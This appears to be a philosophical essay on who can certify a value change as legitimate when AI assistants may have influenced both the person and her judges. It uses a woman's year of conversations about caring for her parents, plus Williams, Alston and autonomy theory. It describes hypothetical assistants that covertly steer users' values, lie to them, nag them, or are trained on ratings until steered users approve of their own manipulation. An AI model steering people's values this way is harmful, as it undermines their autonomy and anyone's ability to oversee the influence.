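# Who can judge a value change legitimate when AI may have shaped the judges

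## Legitimate value change and the regress of certifiers

A value change is a lasting change in what a person or group cares about. For example, a child who meant to become a vet might grow up to care about the violin instead, a new parent might lose interest in an old ambition, and a country might come to care about the suffering of animals it once ignored. Friends, teachers, churches, advertisers and governments have always influenced such changes. AI systems that people talk with in ordinary language can now influence them too, and researchers have begun to measure how much.

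Whether a value change seems acceptable often depends on how it came about. A value change is legitimate if it came about by an acceptable process, whatever one thinks of the resulting values. A certifier is any person, group, institution or system whose verdict would establish that a value change was legitimate. If the AI system that may have changed a person's values may also have influenced the certifier, the certifier's judgment needs certifying too, and so does the judgment of whoever certifies it. This problem is the regress of certifiers.

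### What a value change is

Suppose Ruth's parents are in their eighties and can no longer manage alone. In January she assumes that a daughter should look after her parents in her own house. Through the year she talks most evenings with an AI assistant about her tiredness, her marriage, her father's falls and her brother, who does nothing. By December she thinks that arranging good professional care fulfils her duty to her parents, and that her working life also matters and she was wrong to ignore it. She has put their names down for a care home.

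In *1. Premise one*, an essay in a series on AI and value change, Nora Ammann (2023) distinguishes three forms such a change can take. In replacement, a new value displaces an old one on the same issue, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally and turns vegetarian. Development adds a value without displacing any, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well. Refinement makes an existing value more fine-grained. For example, a person who took honesty to mean not saying false things might come to see misleading silence as dishonest too. Ruth's case is mostly refinement, because she still means to do right by her parents but has changed her idea of what that takes.

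Coercion and changes in factual belief can both look like value change, but neither counts as it. A person at gunpoint may act against everything she cares about without her values changing. A person who likes chocolates will want a yellow box while she believes it contains some, and will lose interest when she learns it is empty, though she likes chocolates as much as ever. Ruth's shift would be of this second kind if it rested wholly on the assistant's report that old people fall less often in care homes, and if she would take her parents back on learning that the report was false. But if she would keep her December view even if her own house were just as safe, then her view of a daughter's duty has changed, and correcting the facts will not undo it. Most real cases will mix changes in belief with changes in values.

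One might object that every case is really a yellow box, and that Ruth's deepest values were fixed all along and she has only found out how to serve them. Ammann answers a similar objection, that adult values already lie dormant in the child, by saying that it works only if the person would have ended up with the same values whatever happened to her. That is hard to believe of Ruth. A year of talks with a sister, a priest, or a differently trained assistant might have led her to share the care with her brother, move in with her parents, or keep her old view with a better conscience. Each of these is a sensible interpretation of doing right by one's parents. So the good sense of Ruth's final view is not evidence that nobody steered her to it, which makes her case harder to judge.

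### Why the question is about process

Whether Ruth's new values are better than her old ones depends on which values we use to judge them. The essay *Choosing for changing selves I* describes this problem for someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to change what she cares about. She could choose by the values she has now or by those she will have later, and the two may conflict. The same problem arises in looking back. In January, Ruth would have called her December self selfish, but by December she thinks she was making a martyr of herself in January. Both judgments rely on the values in dispute. An outsider would judge by a third set of values, and a comment on *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* observes that what counts as corruption under one ethical system counts as improvement under another.

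A standard for the process avoids some of this. Ruth's brother can think her new view deplorable and still grant that she came to it fairly, while her best friend can welcome it but be uneasy about how she got there. People who will never agree on what children owe their parents might agree that drugs, threats and deception are bad ways to settle it.

The standard rules out some changes that almost everyone would welcome, such as making all of humanity peaceful overnight at the press of a button. A certifier also can't play safe by rejecting whatever looks doubtful. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the workshop version of Ammann's argument, holds that AI developers should ensure their systems neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. If Ruth reached her view fairly, a panel that talks her out of it wrongs her.

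### Ammann's test and her three cases

Ammann proposes that a value change is legitimate to the degree that people determine it themselves and can still slow, stop or redirect it. She tests the idea on three people who all come to love jazz, but through different processes.

Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and he comes to love it. He started on his own hunch and could have stopped at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. She may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then weakened her control over how her values changed. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video platform shows next, starts showing clips about the joys of jazz. A few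 weeks later Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books on jazz.

Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's is harder, and Ammann leaves it between the other two. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. But Finley never set out to explore anything, the platform's commercial interest strongly influenced what came up next, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which weakens the ability to stop and think. Ammann calls her account provisional. She regards self-determination as a critical part of legitimacy but doubts that it is the whole, and she wants to try the account on parenting and education, where one person routinely shapes another's values. The account also has difficulty with how becoming a parent changes the parent's own values. Nobody can halt or reverse the change once the child has arrived, yet few people would call the values that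 come with it illegitimate.

A later essay in the series, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, applies the test to AI assistants. An assistant has to guess what its user wants, because no user can fully specify it. Its guesses can improve because it has learned more about the user or because the user has become easier to predict. Ammann imagines an assistant whose suggestions narrow someone's taste in food until burger and fries is always the right answer. This requires no malice from the software or its makers. A long comment on the essay disputes the drift towards predictability, arguing that most recommenders simply pick the next item most likely to be clicked, and that clickbait may well make people more erratic. The commenter worries more about systems trained on long-run objectives, because they can learn to shift a user's values to wherever the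 reward is highest. The commenter adds that even a wholly benevolent company would face the problem, because nobody yet knows how to write down which value changes are legitimate. Until someone does, certifying a value change depends on someone's judgement.

### The regress in five steps

Suppose Ruth's brother objects to the care home and says the assistant talked her into it. Ruth, her family, a hospital ethics panel and finally a regulator of AI products must each judge whether her change of values was legitimate.

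1. A test of legitimacy does not apply itself. Some certifier has to apply it to Ruth's case.
2. Applying it takes judgment: about what counts as steering, how much freedom is enough, and which of a year's conversations matter.
3. The AI system may have shaped that judgment, since talk that can change a person's view of her parents can also change her view of what counts as undue influence.
4. A second certifier who checks the first must also use judgment, and the same system, or a similar one, may have shaped that too.
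5. The institutions behind the certifiers rely on the same systems in their own work, so that an appeal to an institution repeats the fourth step and does not end the chain.

Ammann's verdicts support the second step. She finds Finley's case ambiguous, but the essay on performative predictors treats value change as clearly illegitimate when a company drives it in a whole population through its recommender, because the people affected took no meaningful part in it. The two verdicts may be consistent, since a firm steering a population differs from one person watching videos. But drawing that distinction requires interpreting the test, and the test does not specify how to interpret it.

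The third step is the most damaging, and it applies directly to Ammann's test. If asked whether she could have turned back, Ruth will say that of course she could, because nobody pressed her, she sometimes argued, and she could have shut the laptop at any time. All of that may be true. But her sense that she was free to turn back depends on what she now thinks would have been worth turning back for. If a year of sympathetic conversation taught her to treat the thought "I ought to keep them at home" as guilt and no longer as a reason, she will remember no point at which she had cause to resist, and she will sincerely report that she could have turned back. The test depends on her having been able to change course, and her evidence that she was able to comes from the same mind whose formation is in dispute.

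This difficulty already arises in research. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people lose autonomy in real conversations with language models, needs a rule for separating distorted value judgments from honest ones. It exempts "genuine moral learning", where the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. This is a form of reflective endorsement, a person's approval of her own changed values after thinking them over. A researcher with a transcript seems to have little else to go by, and without the exemption the rule would count genuine learning from a chatbot as distortion. But Ruth would qualify for the exemption whether the assistant had helped her think or had slowly changed what felt authentic to her.

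None of this would trouble us much in Elsa's case. If she insists that she came to jazz freely, her family need not believe her, because they never joined the cult and they know what it does to people. Ruth's family may lack that distance. Her husband uses the same assistant, and her brother asked it how to word his complaint. Her teenage son has used it only for homework, but he has listened to his mother repeat its phrases over dinner for a year. The members of the ethics panel may have had an assistant summarise the file. Ruth's case differs from Elsa's because of common influence, in which the same AI system, or similar ones, influences several certifiers at once.

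The United States gives some indication of how realistic the fifth step is. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* describes a notice that cleared three commercial chatbots for Senate staff and suggested using one of them, Microsoft's Copilot, for talking points, briefing material, research and analysis. The Senate has not authorised the more capable tools that carry out tasks on their own, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most* (2026), but the plain chatbot is the relevant tool in a case like Ruth's. In the executive branch, Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that agencies can now use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a worry that AI could make agency decisions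 harder to explain and defend. So the people who would write or apply a rule about AI influence may draft it with the help of the products it covers.

These reports establish access and some use, but not influence on anyone's values. An official can have a chatbot shorten a memo without adopting its view of filial duty. Use is also far from universal. According to Gallup figures in Semafor's *More employees using AI, survey finds* (2026), 43 percent of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 28 percent in the second quarter of 2024, and 21 percent were frequent users. A regulator could still have staffed a panel then with people who hardly used these systems, though it is less clear whether the regulator could have found people who had not picked up the systems' ideas second-hand.

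The worry predates AI. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, argued that new technologies unsettle the norms by which a society decides whether it wants them. When the contraceptive pill reached the Netherlands, religious authorities warned that it would loosen sexual morals. Sexual morals did change, and most people now see no corruption in it, but these judges grew up with the change. Swierstra thought that technology and morality always shape one another. He did not conclude that the judges' verdict was worthless, but asked for "moral resilience", an attitude both robust and flexible. Unlike the pill, an AI assistant can take part in the debate about its own influence. Ruth can ask her assistant whether it has influenced her too much, and so can the regulator's staff.

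The regress shows only that a verdict of legitimacy comes without a guarantee, because its third and fourth steps say that the AI *may* have shaped a judgment. Parents shape the judgment their children later use to assess their upbringing, yet nobody infers that adults can say nothing about their childhoods. How much the regress matters in practice depends on how far AI systems in fact move people's judgment without their noticing, and on whether different certifiers tend to make the same errors. Suppose that each of the four certifiers in Ruth's case has a one in five chance of wrongly approving an illegitimate change. If their errors are independent, all four will approve such a change one time in 625. If a single common influence produces all the errors, all four will approve it one time in five, so the other three certifiers add no protection beyond the first.

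There are five main responses. The sceptic holds that no judge whom the AI may have influenced can certify a value change. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes a related but narrower claim, that a "regress of evaluators" limits what one agent can establish about another's ability to tell things apart. Defenders of self-correction reply that influenced people can still find and correct their own errors through reflection and argument, as people raised in any culture have had to do. A third group would compare Ruth's December values with a no-AI baseline, meaning how her values would have developed had the assistant not acted. Others look for an external anchor, a standard that the AI under judgment cannot have influenced. They look for it in frozen references, such as stored cases with stored human verdicts, or in judges who have stayed away from the system. The last response is independent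 audit, in which outsiders examine the AI system and the record of what it told Ruth, without having to rely on her word or her family's.

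## The view that no influenced judge can certify a value change

The sceptic holds that once an AI system may have influenced a judge, that judge's approval cannot establish that a value change was legitimate. Even if Ruth's husband, her brother and the hospital ethics panel are all honest and careful, the sceptic argues, that does not protect them if the influence has reached the abilities they would use to look for it. Two separate arguments support this view, one from a recent mathematical theory of evaluation and the other from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who asked when people's acceptance of their rulers counts in the rulers' favour.

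### What a judge cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* describes any judge, human or machine, by the situations that judge cannot tell apart. The judge's partition divides all the situations the judge might face into cells, and two situations are in the same cell if they look the same to the judge. Judge B is at least as sharp as judge A if every one of B's cells lies inside one of A's, so that B never confuses two situations that A can distinguish. Often neither judge is at least as sharp as the other, because each can distinguish some situations that the other confuses.

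A judge's verdict depends only on how a situation looks to the judge, so two situations that look the same always get the same verdict. The paper illustrates this with a marker who reads only the final answer to each problem. She will never notice when a right answer rests on flawed reasoning, and a longer marking scheme won't help if it also mentions only final answers.

Suppose four different histories could have led Ruth to her December view, and two judges look into them: the ethics panel and her best friend, who has known her since school. If two histories have the same letter in a judge's column of the table, that judge cannot tell them apart.

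| History | How Ruth came to her view | Panel | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She thought it through, and the assistant helped her think | A | P |
| 2 | The assistant slowly taught her to hear duty as guilt | A | Q |
| 3 | The assistant told her false stories about daughters who ruined their lives | B | R |
| 4 | The assistant nagged her every evening until she came round | C | R |

The panel can recognise lies and nagging in a transcript. But histories 1 and 2 both leave transcripts of patient, courteous talk in which Ruth says most of the important things herself, and the panel sees no difference between them. It must therefore give both the same verdict, whatever rule it adopts. Since history 1 is legitimate and history 2 is not, the panel will be wrong about one of them.

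The panel might call in an expert, but it would need to know whether she can distinguish cases any better than it can. In the paper's echo test, the panel sends the expert a case, and she passes if she sends back something the panel cannot tell from the original. By Corollary 11, if she passes on every case, she is at least as sharp as the panel, but the panel cannot tell from her passes whether she is exactly as sharp or much sharper. If she fails on any case, and she was trying to pass and knew how the panel sees things, then she confuses at least one pair of cases that the panel can distinguish.

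Four histories can be divided into cells in fifteen ways. A full pass rules out thirteen of them, leaving only the panel's own partition and the one that separates all four histories. These two differ only in whether the expert can tell honest reflection from slow steering, which is what the panel needed to know about her. A harder exam would not settle this, because the paper proves that no test the panel can grade reveals more about what an examinee can distinguish than this one does.

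Ruth's friend does worse on the test than the expert. She knows when Ruth is using somebody else's words, so she can tell history 1 from history 2. But she counts both lies and nagging as bullying, so she cannot tell history 3 from history 4. When the panel tests her on those two, she gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. The panel learns nothing from this about how well she judges histories 1 and 2, where it cannot check her answers. If it dropped her for failing, it would lose the one person who could have answered its question. The panel and the friend can separate all four histories only by working together.

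### Why the regress lacks grounding

The panel would have to trust the friend on the pair of cases where it cannot check her in order to use her judgment. An appendix to *What Lies Beyond Perception* treats this as a general problem, because certifying that a judge is sharp enough requires a sharper judge, who would then need to be certified too.

The chain of judges can be finite. With four histories, a sequence in which each judge is strictly sharper than the one before has at most four members, and the fourth would tell all four histories apart. But nothing guarantees that any actual judge is that sharp, and if one were, the less sharp judges could not establish it. The regress therefore fails, whatever its length, because every certificate depends on a judge whose own adequacy nobody has certified.

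If two files look identical to the panel and the expert reliably gives visibly different answers to them, she must be seeing something the panel misses. But the panel still can't tell whether her answers are right, because an expert who had the labels "steered" and "free" backwards would impress it just as much.

None of this casts doubt on the facts. One of the four histories is Ruth's, whoever can or cannot establish it.

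The paper is about testing AI models, especially whether a test can show that a model lacks an ability. It does not discuss judges whom the model under test has changed, so applying it to Ruth's family is an inference. Suppose her husband could once tell reflection from steering, but after a year of using the same assistant the two look alike to him. He is now in the panel's position, and he is unlikely to notice his loss, because Corollary 14 of the paper shows that a judge who confuses two situations cannot discover this from how they look when they come up separately.

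The inference depends on the factual premise that talking with an AI system blurs this particular distinction, which the mathematics doesn't establish. The influence might instead change a judge's standards. Ruth's husband might see clearly that the assistant steered her and no longer mind. In that case he can still distinguish the histories, so the theorem does not apply to him. The sceptic can still object to his verdict, but only on other grounds.

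Corollary 14 also covers only situations that a judge meets one at a time. If the husband sees the two transcripts side by side, he faces a new situation, about which the theory makes no prediction, and he may well spot the difference. Real judges also seldom miss steering entirely or see it fully. A panel that partly notices steering could learn something by reading many cases, and the paper leaves open whether its results extend to partial perception.

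### Williams's critical theory principle

The political argument starts from the difference between governing people and merely dominating them. Rulers who keep order by terror leave their subjects in fear of violence, which is the problem politics exists to solve. In *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory*, an essay in a 2005 collection, Williams therefore requires a state to offer its subjects a justification they can accept. But a state that runs the schools and the newspapers may be able to produce that acceptance itself. So he adds the critical theory principle, under which people's agreement to a justification "does not count" if the coercive power that needs justifying produced it.

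The principle rests on an argument from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which Aytac sets out in detail in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2021). People at the bottom of an unequal society believe that it is just, because their instructors taught them so. They trust the instructors because of the position the instructors hold in a society they take to be just. If they look for an independent way to check the instructors' authority, they find none. Aytac calls this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source or faculty to show its own reliability.

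Ruth is in a similar position when she vouches for her assistant. She says it was fair to her and helped her see her duty to her parents more clearly. If talking with the assistant produced that opinion, by Williams's reasoning it should not count in the assistant's favour. The same goes for her husband's opinion if he formed it through the same assistant.

The principle doesn't fit Ruth's case as it stands, because Williams wrote about coercive power and nobody coerced her. Rossi (2024) argues in *Critical Responsiveness* that the principle should also cover political power that works without coercion, because a focus on coercion distracts from power itself. A harder problem is that in *Truth and Truthfulness* Williams disqualifies a moral claim when someone's power is the *sole* reason a person accepts it. Ruth had other reasons, such as her father's falls, her tiredness and the state of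 her marriage. To disqualify her approval, the sceptic has to drop the word "sole", but then the principle applies to nearly everything anyone believes.

Williams saw that the difficulty was deciding what counts as "produced by". He answered with a thought experiment in which the people concerned come to understand properly how they acquired the belief, and we ask whether they would then give it up. *Political realism as ideology critique* (Prinz and Rossi, 2017) examines this test closely. For Ruth, it might mean going through the year's transcripts with someone who points out where the assistant changed the subject or praised one answer over another. This could be useful, but the Ruth of December would be the one reading the transcripts and deciding whether the praise mattered, and the sceptic doubts her judgement on that question.

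### Can the principle become a workable test?

Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, thinks that the principle fails where we need it. It requires us to say what people would have accepted if the power had not influenced them. Take a citizen whom the state indoctrinated as a child. We can imagine histories without the indoctrination in which she rejects the regime, and others in which she comes to accept it anyway. Newey sees no clear way to decide which history is relevant, and he suspects that people will choose the one that fits their existing politics. Ruth's brother, who opposes the care home, will imagine an uninfluenced Ruth keeping her parents with her, while the friend, who thinks Ruth should have chosen it years ago, will imagine her choosing the same care home by March.

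Part of Newey's argument supports the sceptic, though. He describes a "power loop", in which an authority's attempt to justify itself to the people under it is an exercise of the power in question. The justification then raises the question it was meant to settle. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant whether it has been pushing her, and it replies tactfully that the choice was always hers. The reply may be true, but it is also part of another conversation with the assistant, and may itself influence her. Newey adds that calling something a power loop does not settle whether the justification succeeds.

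Aytac objects that the principle rules out too much. He imagines a ruler whose discrimination against outsiders gives the insiders a shared identity and an emotional bond with the ruler. The insiders accept the ruler's authority purely because of that bond. The principle disqualifies their acceptance because the ruler's power produced it. Yet the ruler does not dominate the insiders, just as a police officer who arrests an attacker does not dominate a citizen who then feels safe enough to go out late. Aytac would therefore add a second condition, that acceptance fails to count only if the ruler also exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept his authority.

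This is a good objection to a theory of when states dominate their subjects, which is what Williams wanted, but it matters less for certifiers. Ruth's teenage son uses the assistant only for homework, but he has picked up his mother's phrases at dinner. Nobody dominates him, but if he says that his mother reached her view fairly, his word is weak evidence because he is partly repeating what the assistant said to her. Aytac himself thinks the insiders formed their belief badly, so the sceptic can accept Aytac's revision for states and keep the broader principle for judging witnesses.

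Prinz and Rossi have a different worry, that Williams relies on an unacknowledged moral premise. If manufactured acceptance is wrong because somebody violated people's freedom, then the violation alone explains the wrong, and the history of the belief adds nothing. But rejecting a belief purely because of its history commits the genetic fallacy, since a belief with a bad origin can still be true. They avoid this dilemma by treating the matter as a question of reliability. A journal doesn't let authors referee their own papers because self-refereeing is an unreliable way to find out whether a paper is good. The editor need not think that the author is dishonest or the paper bad to apply this rule.

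Rossi develops this into a method. Investigators trace the origins of the stories that people tell in support of a power. They discount the stories that the power itself produced, and give weight only to the acceptance that remains. His simplest example is apartheid South Africa, where historical and ethnographic evidence debunks the official stories about ethnic origins. Discounting a story removes one reason for supporting an institution, but it does not show that the story is false or that the institution is bad. Rossi reports, however, that Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, give weight to acceptance even when power has generated it, provided that the rulers act in keeping with their subjects' values.

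Someone would have to do the tracing in Ruth's case. Historians can trace the apartheid stories because the apartheid state did not shape every historian. But if the assistant has influenced everyone who might read Ruth's transcripts, their findings need certifying too. Rossi's method works when some competent investigators are free of the influence they are investigating, and the sceptic doubts that any will be free of AI's influence.

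### The objection from upbringing

Ruth most likely learned her January belief, that a daughter should take her parents in, from her own parents. They had almost complete power over her when she was a child, and they now stand to benefit from the belief. By Williams's principle, her January belief looks no better than her December one, and perhaps worse.

Newey uses schools to make the general point. They teach habits of obedience, and the state decides what else they teach. They also make children learn Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and the compulsion does not make the law false or the children wrong to accept it. If influence as such disqualifies a judgement, it disqualifies everyone's judgements about everything, and the sceptic has told us nothing specific about Ruth.

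Rossi partly answers this. He says that people get many of their beliefs about their society from that society, and that there is often nothing wrong with how they get them. He becomes suspicious when power is very unequal and the people who hold most of it also supply the stories that justify it. He accepts that this casts doubt on families as well as states. But unequal power cannot set the assistant apart, because a parent has far more power over a small child than an assistant has over Ruth.

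The sceptic has a better answer, which is that the same AI may have influenced all the judges. Ruth's parents shaped her, but her husband, her friend and the members of the panel grew up in other families, with other ideas of what daughters owe. People from different families tend to have different blind spots, so they can correct one another. *What Lies Beyond Perception* makes this idea exact by saying that a new judge adds to what a group can distinguish only if she can tell apart two situations that all the others confuse. Two judges who draw the same distinctions therefore count as one. If one assistant has blurred the same distinction for Ruth, her husband and the panel, then on that point asking all three is no better than asking one of them. Whether AI systems do leave different people with the same blind spots is a question of fact.

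The sceptic can also suppose that a company trains its assistant on users' ratings, so that training strengthens whatever users approve of. Ruth's satisfaction with her new values is then close to what the training selected for. Parents want approval too, but they often forgo it, and one child's good mood at bedtime does not affect how a million other children's parents behave.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose nine in ten people whose values changed fairly approve of the change, and four in ten steered people do. If the odds that Ruth's change was fair were even before she approved of it, her approval moves them to nine to four. But if training has raised approval among steered people to nine in ten as well, her approval leaves the odds even.

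This answer means the sceptic need not condemn every upbringing, but it makes the position depend on how particular systems work and who uses them. Much of the argument would not apply to a family whose members used different assistants, none trained on ratings. A single national curriculum is also a common influence, and advertisers and politicians also seek approval, so AI may differ from them only in degree.

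The sceptic also learned what counts as undue influence from teachers, books and perhaps an AI assistant, so the claim that no influenced judge can certify anything is itself an influenced judgement. The mathematics is fairly safe from this objection because other people can check a proof and, as Newey notes, proving a theorem does not usually involve a relation of power. The claim that the mathematics applies to Ruth's family is less safe.

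The sceptic can reply that the argument uses our standards only to show what follows from them. If the standards are sound, no influenced judge can certify a value change, and if they are unsound, we never had a valid certificate. This is a fair reply about certification. But to show that an influenced judge's opinion is worthless, the sceptic would need a trustworthy way to measure how often such judges are wrong, and by the sceptic's own argument, nobody could vouch for one.

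### What is left without a certificate

The same reasoning implies that no one can certify that Ruth's change was illegitimate. If her family treated every uncertified change as a bad one, they would hold her to her January values, which nobody has certified either. A society that did this would risk lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that it blocks later changes, including legitimate ones.

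So the partition theory and Williams's principle, as far as they apply, show that no final certificate is available, but not that there is no evidence. Suppose the panel starts by thinking Ruth's four possible histories equally likely. It reads the transcripts and rules out lies and nagging, which raises the chance that she reached her view fairly from one in four to one in two. Then it asks the friend, who says that this is still Ruth talking. If the friend judges such cases correctly three times in four, whether or not the change was fair, the chance rises to three in four. A sceptic could object that nobody has certified the friend's record. But her word would be no evidence only if she did no better than a coin toss, and neither argument shows that.

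## The view that influenced people can still correct themselves

If some evidence remains even where no certificate is possible, Ruth can look for it herself. Defenders of self-correction think nobody has ever had anything better, because people cannot step outside their upbringing, their language and everything they have read to judge them. Yet some people whose parents taught them that girls should not go to university have argued themselves out of that belief, often using ideas of fairness they learned from the same parents. On this view, Ruth can correct herself while still under the assistant's influence if she notices when two of her convictions clash, listens to people who disagree with her, and gives way when she has lost an argument.

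This makes Ruth a judge in her own case. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, observes that the rule against this may serve courts well but is harder to follow in our own thinking, where we often have no choice but to judge ourselves. In one of his examples, a person forms the opinion that a female candidate's qualifications are slightly inferior. To investigate whether bias produced that opinion, the person has to use the same mind that formed it.

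### Reid's suspect and Alston's goldfinch

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it absurd to use a faculty to prove its own reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports that he compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. An honest man and a liar would both say yes, so the answer is useless. Reid still trusted our faculties because he took their reliability to be self-evident. That doesn't help Ruth much, since it isn't self-evident that a year of evening talks with an assistant left her judgment sound.

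The American philosopher William Alston gave circular support a better defence in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He asks how we could show that our senses are reliable. The simplest way is to collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and count how many are true. Suppose 97 percent are. To find that out, somebody had to look for the goldfinch, look at a photograph of it, or read an instrument. The argument doesn't assume as a premise that the senses are reliable, so it isn't crudely circular, like "it is so, therefore it is so". But it is epistemically circular, because we had to rely on the senses to get every premise.

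Alston argues that the goldfinch argument can nevertheless justify its conclusion. Someone who seems to see a goldfinch, and has no strong reason to doubt it, is justified in believing that one is there, even if she hasn't first shown that her eyesight is reliable. Her premises can therefore be justified before her conclusion is, and can then support it. An opponent might insist that she must justify trusting her eyes before she can use those premises. Alston replies that she would then have to justify trusting whatever she used to do that, and so on forever. At some point it has to be enough that a condition for justification in fact holds, without her having shown that it does, and he sees no reason why that point should not come at the start.

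The reply depends on the difference between having justification for a belief and showing that one has it. Alston accepts that nobody can show that all her beliefs are justified. Anyone who tries to justify each belief, then each premise she used, and then each premise behind those will soon assume what she set out to prove. He compares this to tying things down with rope. We can tie down any one belief as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope. The regress of certifiers has the same structure. On Alston's account, this means nobody can completely demonstrate that Ruth's change was fair, but she may still have good reason to think it was.

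Suppose Ruth looks back carefully over the year and concludes that she thought the matter through. If her ability to review her own thinking is in fact sound, her conclusion can be justified even though nobody has certified that ability.

That "if" matters because, as Alston admits in a later book quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we could say the same of gazing into a crystal ball. If crystal balls are reliable, a crystal-gazer can use the record of their successes to show it. The argument therefore doesn't help us tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Jonathan Vogel illustrates the problem with the case of Roxanne, who trusts her car's petrol gauge without knowing whether it works. Each time she looks at it, she forms one belief about what the gauge reads and another about how much petrol is in the tank. Both beliefs come from the gauge, so they always agree, and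 after many such looks she concludes that the gauge is accurate. It is accurate, but she has learned nothing about it by this method. Ruth would be doing much the same if she judged each of her past year's decisions by her December values and was reassured to find that they kept coming out right.

To avoid this result, philosophers can require Roxanne to know her gauge is reliable before she learns anything from it. But if they apply that requirement to every source of belief, including the ones she would use to check the gauge, nobody can know anything. According to the encyclopedia, no solution is completely satisfactory.

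Alston's argument is also of limited use to Ruth because he is defending sources of belief as broad as sight and memory. He sets aside the question of how finely to divide them, though he notes that broad and narrow descriptions of the same case may differ in reliability. Ruth's reflection may have an excellent record in general, but her reflection about her parents may not, after a year of discussing them with one assistant. Her brother is worried about this narrower kind of reflection.

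The other point is that people cannot settle a live doubt about a faculty by using that faculty. Someone who doubts her colour vision cannot restore her confidence by noting that a tomato is red, because her doubt applies to that observation too. Alston himself says that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade anyone who rejects its conclusion in practice as well as in words. So Ruth may rely on her sense of what is a reason and what is mere guilt while she has no particular cause to question it. But if she gets good evidence that the assistant distorted that sense, consulting it again will not settle the doubt.

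### Whose reflection counts as her own?

A similar regress appears in philosophical theories of autonomy, which try to say when a person's desires are really hers. The best-known theory begins with Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt noticed that people have desires about their desires. One addict takes a drug but wishes the craving didn't move him to take it, while another is glad that it does. Only the unwilling addict acts against a will that he recognises as his own. By this standard, Ruth's new desire for her parents to go into professional care looks like hers, because when she thinks about it she is content to act on it.

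Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If we can ask whether the want is really Ruth's, we can also ask whether her contentment with it is really hers, and going up another level only repeats the question. Frankfurt had said that a person can end this series of questions by committing herself decisively to one desire. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to consider the next question. He proposed to look at what a person judges worth doing rather than what she happens to want. This works better for the unwilling addict, who judges his craving to be bad. But what Ruth judges worth doing is exactly what changed during the year, so Watson's proposal doesn't resolve her case.

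Frankfurt and Watson look at how a person's attitudes fit together at one time. Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), argued that this cannot be enough to show that she runs her own life. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value the work. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things as well. The dean wants more publications and hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same values as Ann without Beth's knowledge. On reflection, Beth approves of her new life as fully as Ann does of hers. Nothing about their present attitudes explains why Ann runs her own life and Beth doesn't. Mele finds the explanation in their histories. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she cannot shed.

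Mele's account deals well with Beth and with Elsa, whose cult used drugs and psychological pressure to make her love jazz. Its implications for Ruth are less clear, because someone has to decide whether the assistant worked through her capacities or bypassed them. It gave her arguments, sympathy and questions, and she answered them, so in one sense it worked through her capacities. But if it responded more warmly whenever she called her sense of duty "guilt", and she gradually adopted the word, we might say it bypassed them.

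John Christman gave the person's own reflection a larger role. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asked whether she resisted the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would have resisted if she had attended to it. Ruth could test this by reading the transcripts from January onwards and asking at each stage whether she objects to what was happening. Christman saw that a hypnotist's victim might read such a record calmly, so he also required that nothing had inhibited the person's reflection and that it be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

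These additions are sensible, but they have the same problem as Williams's test, because Ruth would be reading as the person she is in December. If she reflects on whether the year has distorted how she reads, that reflection must also meet Christman's conditions.

A defender of Christman can answer much as Alston would. Christman's conditions define autonomy, and Ruth meets them if her reflection is undistorted, whether or not anyone can prove it. Her lack of proof therefore does not show that she lacks autonomy. This answer is less helpful to the hospital ethics panel, which has to decide whether she is more like Ann or Beth.

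### When learning of an influence should lower confidence

If Ruth may trust her reflection until she has good reason to doubt it, we need to know what counts as a good reason. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction about language and that Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, although both had heard the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. But influences of this kind affect almost everything we believe, so they cannot all be grounds for giving up a belief.

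Vavova uses a thought experiment to separate the worrying cases from the harmless ones. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and go home convinced that it works. Then the researchers email to say that they hid subliminal cues in the video for half of the participants, to make them misread the data, and that they won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably argue that because pet therapy works and you believe it does, you must have seen the video without the cues. The email has turned a mere possibility that somebody tampered with your thinking into a 50 percent chance.

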